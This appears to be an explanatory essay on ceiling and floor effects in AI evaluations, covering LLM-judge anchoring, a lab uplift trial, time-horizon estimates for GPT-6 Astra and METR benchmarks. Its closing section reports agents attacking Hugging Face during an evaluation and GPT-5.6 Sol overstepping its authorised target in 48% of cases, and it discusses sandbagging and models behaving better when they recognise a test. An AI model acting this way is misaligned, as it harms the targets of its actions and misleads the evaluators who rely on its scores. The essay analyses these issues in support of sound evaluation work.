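Researchers can sometimes test directly whether their result comes from a ceiling. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models that grade texts drift towards an earlier grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, both without background information and with a note that presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was in fact a random number below 4. With the note, seven models gave clearly lower grades, by between 0.03 and 0.71 points, and the eighth hardly changed.

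The ceiling could also explain the drop in grades, because the texts were fairly good. A text that scores close to 5 has little room to rise, so anything that makes its grades more erratic will lower their average. If the ceiling caused the whole drop, texts with lower grades should show no drop.

Kapetanovic and colleagues first compared the drop with the distance from the ceiling across 160 pairs of model and text. For each point further from 5, the drop was 0.21 points smaller (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41), as the ceiling explanation predicts. After they allowed for differences between models and kinds of text, the estimate was 0.30, but its interval ran from −0.05 to 0.65. Among the 60 pairs with an average grade of at least 3.0 and below 4.5 without the note, grades still fell in 50, by 0.23 points on average (interval 0.10 to 0.34), close to the average drop of 0.25 across all eight models.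 The ceiling may have added to the drop, but it can't account for most of it.

The 60 pairs were selected using the same grades that were then compared. The resulting bias is probably tiny, because each average comes from up to 400 grades. A test with high earlier scores would better distinguish anchoring from a ceiling effect. The earlier scores in the notes were all below 4, so either effect would lower the grades of most texts. If a mediocre text came with an earlier score of 5, anchoring should raise its grade, which a ceiling can't do.

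### The biology trial with both groups at the floor

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is harder to interpret, because both groups scored near the floor on the main outcome. LLMs had already outperformed experts on written tests of designing and troubleshooting experiments. Hong and colleagues tested whether LLMs would also help novices with real laboratory work. The few earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or only short tasks. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they learned which group was which, and independent assessors judged the results.

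The completion rates, 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without, are informative in absolute terms. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower with LLMs to 7 points higher, so the improvement of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for is very unlikely. The same method puts the upper limit for the true completion rate with LLMs at about 13%, which means that most novices could not finish this work in eight weeks even with the models of mid-2025.

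Nine successes across both groups are too few to estimate the relative effect precisely. The interval for the ratio of the odds runs from about 0.2 to 3, so LLMs could have cut the odds of success to a fifth or tripled them. The trial therefore doesn't prove that LLMs give no help, since a low success rate doesn't imply a small effect. The importance of this uncertainty depends on how many people might try. If the completion rate rose from 6% to 12%, ten people would produce less than one extra success on average, but a thousand would produce 60.

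The intermediate steps were further from the floor, and the LLM group did better on 21 of the 22. If the steps were independent, chance would almost never produce this result. But the same people attempted all of them, and an early advantage can carry over to later steps, so the 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. The pooled estimate is 1.4 times for a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62), which implies about an 85% chance that LLMs gave at least some help, if the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. This pooled estimate is the best single estimate from the trial, although it concerns progress on individual tasks, not completion of the whole sequence.

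If the trial were repeated at the same difficulty, detecting a doubling of the odds from a completion rate of 6.6% would take about 400 people per group, five times as many as took part, according to the two-sided formula used earlier. A trial with an easier core sequence or more time would show more with fewer people.

### GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* explains that Astra scored so close to the ceiling that the evaluators had to try several ways of estimating its time horizon.

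| Benchmarks in the fit | Best-fitting horizon | Median over resampled data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 with short answers | 150 minutes | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task |
| The same 31 and ten invented ones, all scored 0% | 18.7 minutes | 22.8 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| 37, including longer answers | 4.1 hours | 12.5 hours | 35 minutes to 1,157 hours |
| The same 37 and the ten invented ones | 25.4 minutes | 31.8 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours |

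Removing the saturated benchmarks from the first set, instead of adding invented ones, gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes. The evaluators themselves judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They note that this fits a UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes, which is based on mathematics alone.

The estimates vary so much because the curve for the real benchmarks is very shallow. Its fitted accuracy falls only from 80% for one-minute tasks to 50% for 150-minute tasks. On such a curve, a small change in overall accuracy shifts the crossing point a long way. Lowering the curve by 0.3 log-odds units would cut the horizon by about two thirds. The invented failures make the curve twice as steep, so the same change would cut the horizon by only about 40%.

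The task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time hardly depends on these choices, because the suite has plenty of tasks that short. It was 60 seconds on the 31 real benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with the ten invented benchmarks of pure failure added. The added failures make the curve steeper, and a steeper curve also has to be higher for short tasks. The increase therefore reflects the curve's shape rather than Astra's ability.

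### The dispute over the invented failures

A commenter asked what evidence justified the assumption of 0%, since adding the zeros changed the estimate so much that the fitted curve could not have predicted them. The evaluators replied that the curve is uninformative when so many tasks are saturated, and that Astra does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku and a number puzzle called KenKen. They thought it reasonable to suppose that there are very long tasks Astra can't do without writing anything down. They also tested how much the estimate depends on the assumption. The next table shows their results when the shortest invented tasks take two hours.

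| Invented benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The reply answers only part of the objection. Astra would plausibly fail every task that takes a person 32 hours, but it is much less certain that it would fail every task that takes two hours. With only three invented benchmarks, whose tasks take 32, 64 and 128 hours, the median is 60 minutes and the interval runs from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. Assuming zeros only for very long tasks therefore gives almost three times the main estimate. The table also shows that the interval narrows as more invented benchmarks are added, even though they add no new data. Most of the precision in the range from 8 minutes to an hour comes from the assumed zeros. The evaluators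 call the method "not super principled" and want more benchmarks with longer problems.

Removing the saturated benchmarks has the opposite weakness, because it discards the tasks that Astra does best. The evaluators say that the resulting 9.2 minutes is probably too low. The bias is even clearer in the median across the 16 benchmarks that gave usable individual horizons, which was about two to three minutes. The evaluators suggest comparing this with the 3.0 minutes they had estimated for GPT-5.5. That comparison would make Astra no better than its predecessor, although Astra scored at least as high on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Astra's figure leaves out tasks that it has mastered but that are still included in the figure for GPT-5.5.

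These choices affect the lower limit much less. With the 31 short-answer benchmarks, it is 13 minutes when no invented benchmarks are added and between 6 and 11 minutes in every variation that adds them. The larger set of 37 gives higher limits. The data therefore support a horizon of at least several minutes, but no particular upper limit. This assumes that one number can describe such an uneven set of skills, since individual horizons ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a sabotage-detection task.

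### Reporting a lower bound

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons for models that are allowed to reason and use tools in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of METR's task set, METR gave its horizon as "at least 16 hours" and did not create harder tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Five tasks are too few to estimate a horizon with any precision, since even a model that solved all five might have a true success rate of only 55% on tasks of that length.

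In "at least 16 hours", 16 hours is roughly where the suite runs out of tasks. It is easy to misread as the statistical lower limit, which is 8.5 hours. The phrase is still more honest than a precise figure because it makes clear that a better model could get the same result.

Changes over time are more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined the human times that METR uses to measure task difficulty. METR averages only successful human attempts and estimates the times for tasks that no person completed, so the human data have a floor effect too. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have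 given the harder tasks to stronger people, and this possible bias remains untested.

Equal ratios of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Astra's tasks had a similar flat stretch, the difference between 9 and 19 minutes would reflect little difference in capability.

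METR has since extended its suite. The update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With real tasks of this kind, evaluators can measure failure instead of making assumptions about it. The tasks' difficulty is still uncertain, because people can rarely spend weeks on a task just to provide a reference time.

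### When a score of zero is the finding

On one of METR's new tasks, the models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. This floor result suggests that models cannot yet take over this part of AI research, but it doesn't show which model came closest or how soon one might succeed. It also depends on the researchers' standard, since a more lenient panel might have accepted some of the designs.

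Scores of zero matter most in safety evaluations, where developers may treat a model as safe because it never succeeded at a dangerous task or never misbehaved. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model misbehaves by going beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%.

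Even a small test would show the difference between the models. A model that oversteps 48% of the time would complete ten independent runs without overstepping only about once in 700 tests. Supporting the claim that Astra will not overstep at all takes far more runs. By the bound for zero successes, 50 clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 5.8%, and 1,000 with one as high as 0.3%. At 0.3%, a model that faced similar situations a million times would overstep about 3,000 times. The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better there than in ordinary use, and extra runs of the same test would not reveal the difference.

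A floor score on a test of a dangerous ability doesn't show whether the model tried as hard as it could. The model may have failed because it refused, had a poor prompt, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A commenter on the Astra estimates also raised this possibility, and was optimistic about monitoring only if the scores were genuine. Counting more failures can't show whether the model tried, because a model that always refuses will fail every attempt, whether there are ten or a thousand.

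Astra's results without written reasoning show how much the set-up can affect scores. The evaluators used a different system prompt than for earlier models because it helped Astra answer well immediately. Adding meaningless filler text then raised its competition mathematics score by about 12 points, so the score without filler understated what the model could do. If a dangerous task had been just out of reach, adding filler might have turned some of the failures into successes.

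Several kinds of evidence make a zero more convincing:

- The model succeeds at harmless tasks that need similar skills and take about as long, with the same prompt and tools.
- The transcripts contain serious attempts, with few refusals and no obvious mistakes that the model avoids elsewhere.
- The score stays at zero with better tools, a larger budget and many attempts per task.
- A version without safeguards also fails, even after some training on similar tasks.

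These results don't prove that the model tried its hardest, but each one rules out an unintentional or deliberate cause of failure. The comparison with harmless tasks is especially useful, because a model that solves the harmless version of a problem but never the dangerous one is probably refusing or holding back.

A difficulty ladder can be used to estimate how far a model is from succeeding, which a count of failures can't show. Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks on one rung and 12% on a rung two log-odds units harder, and that the dangerous task is six units harder than the first rung. The success curve predicts a rate of about 0.25% on the dangerous task, far below the upper bound of 5.8% from 50 failures alone. This prediction is reliable only if the curve continues in the same way and the dangerous task needs the same skills as the tasks on the ladder. The model would need to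 improve by 3.8 units to reach a success rate of 10%. Astra gained more than that over GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, so even a well-supported finding of near-zero success may hold for only one generation of models.
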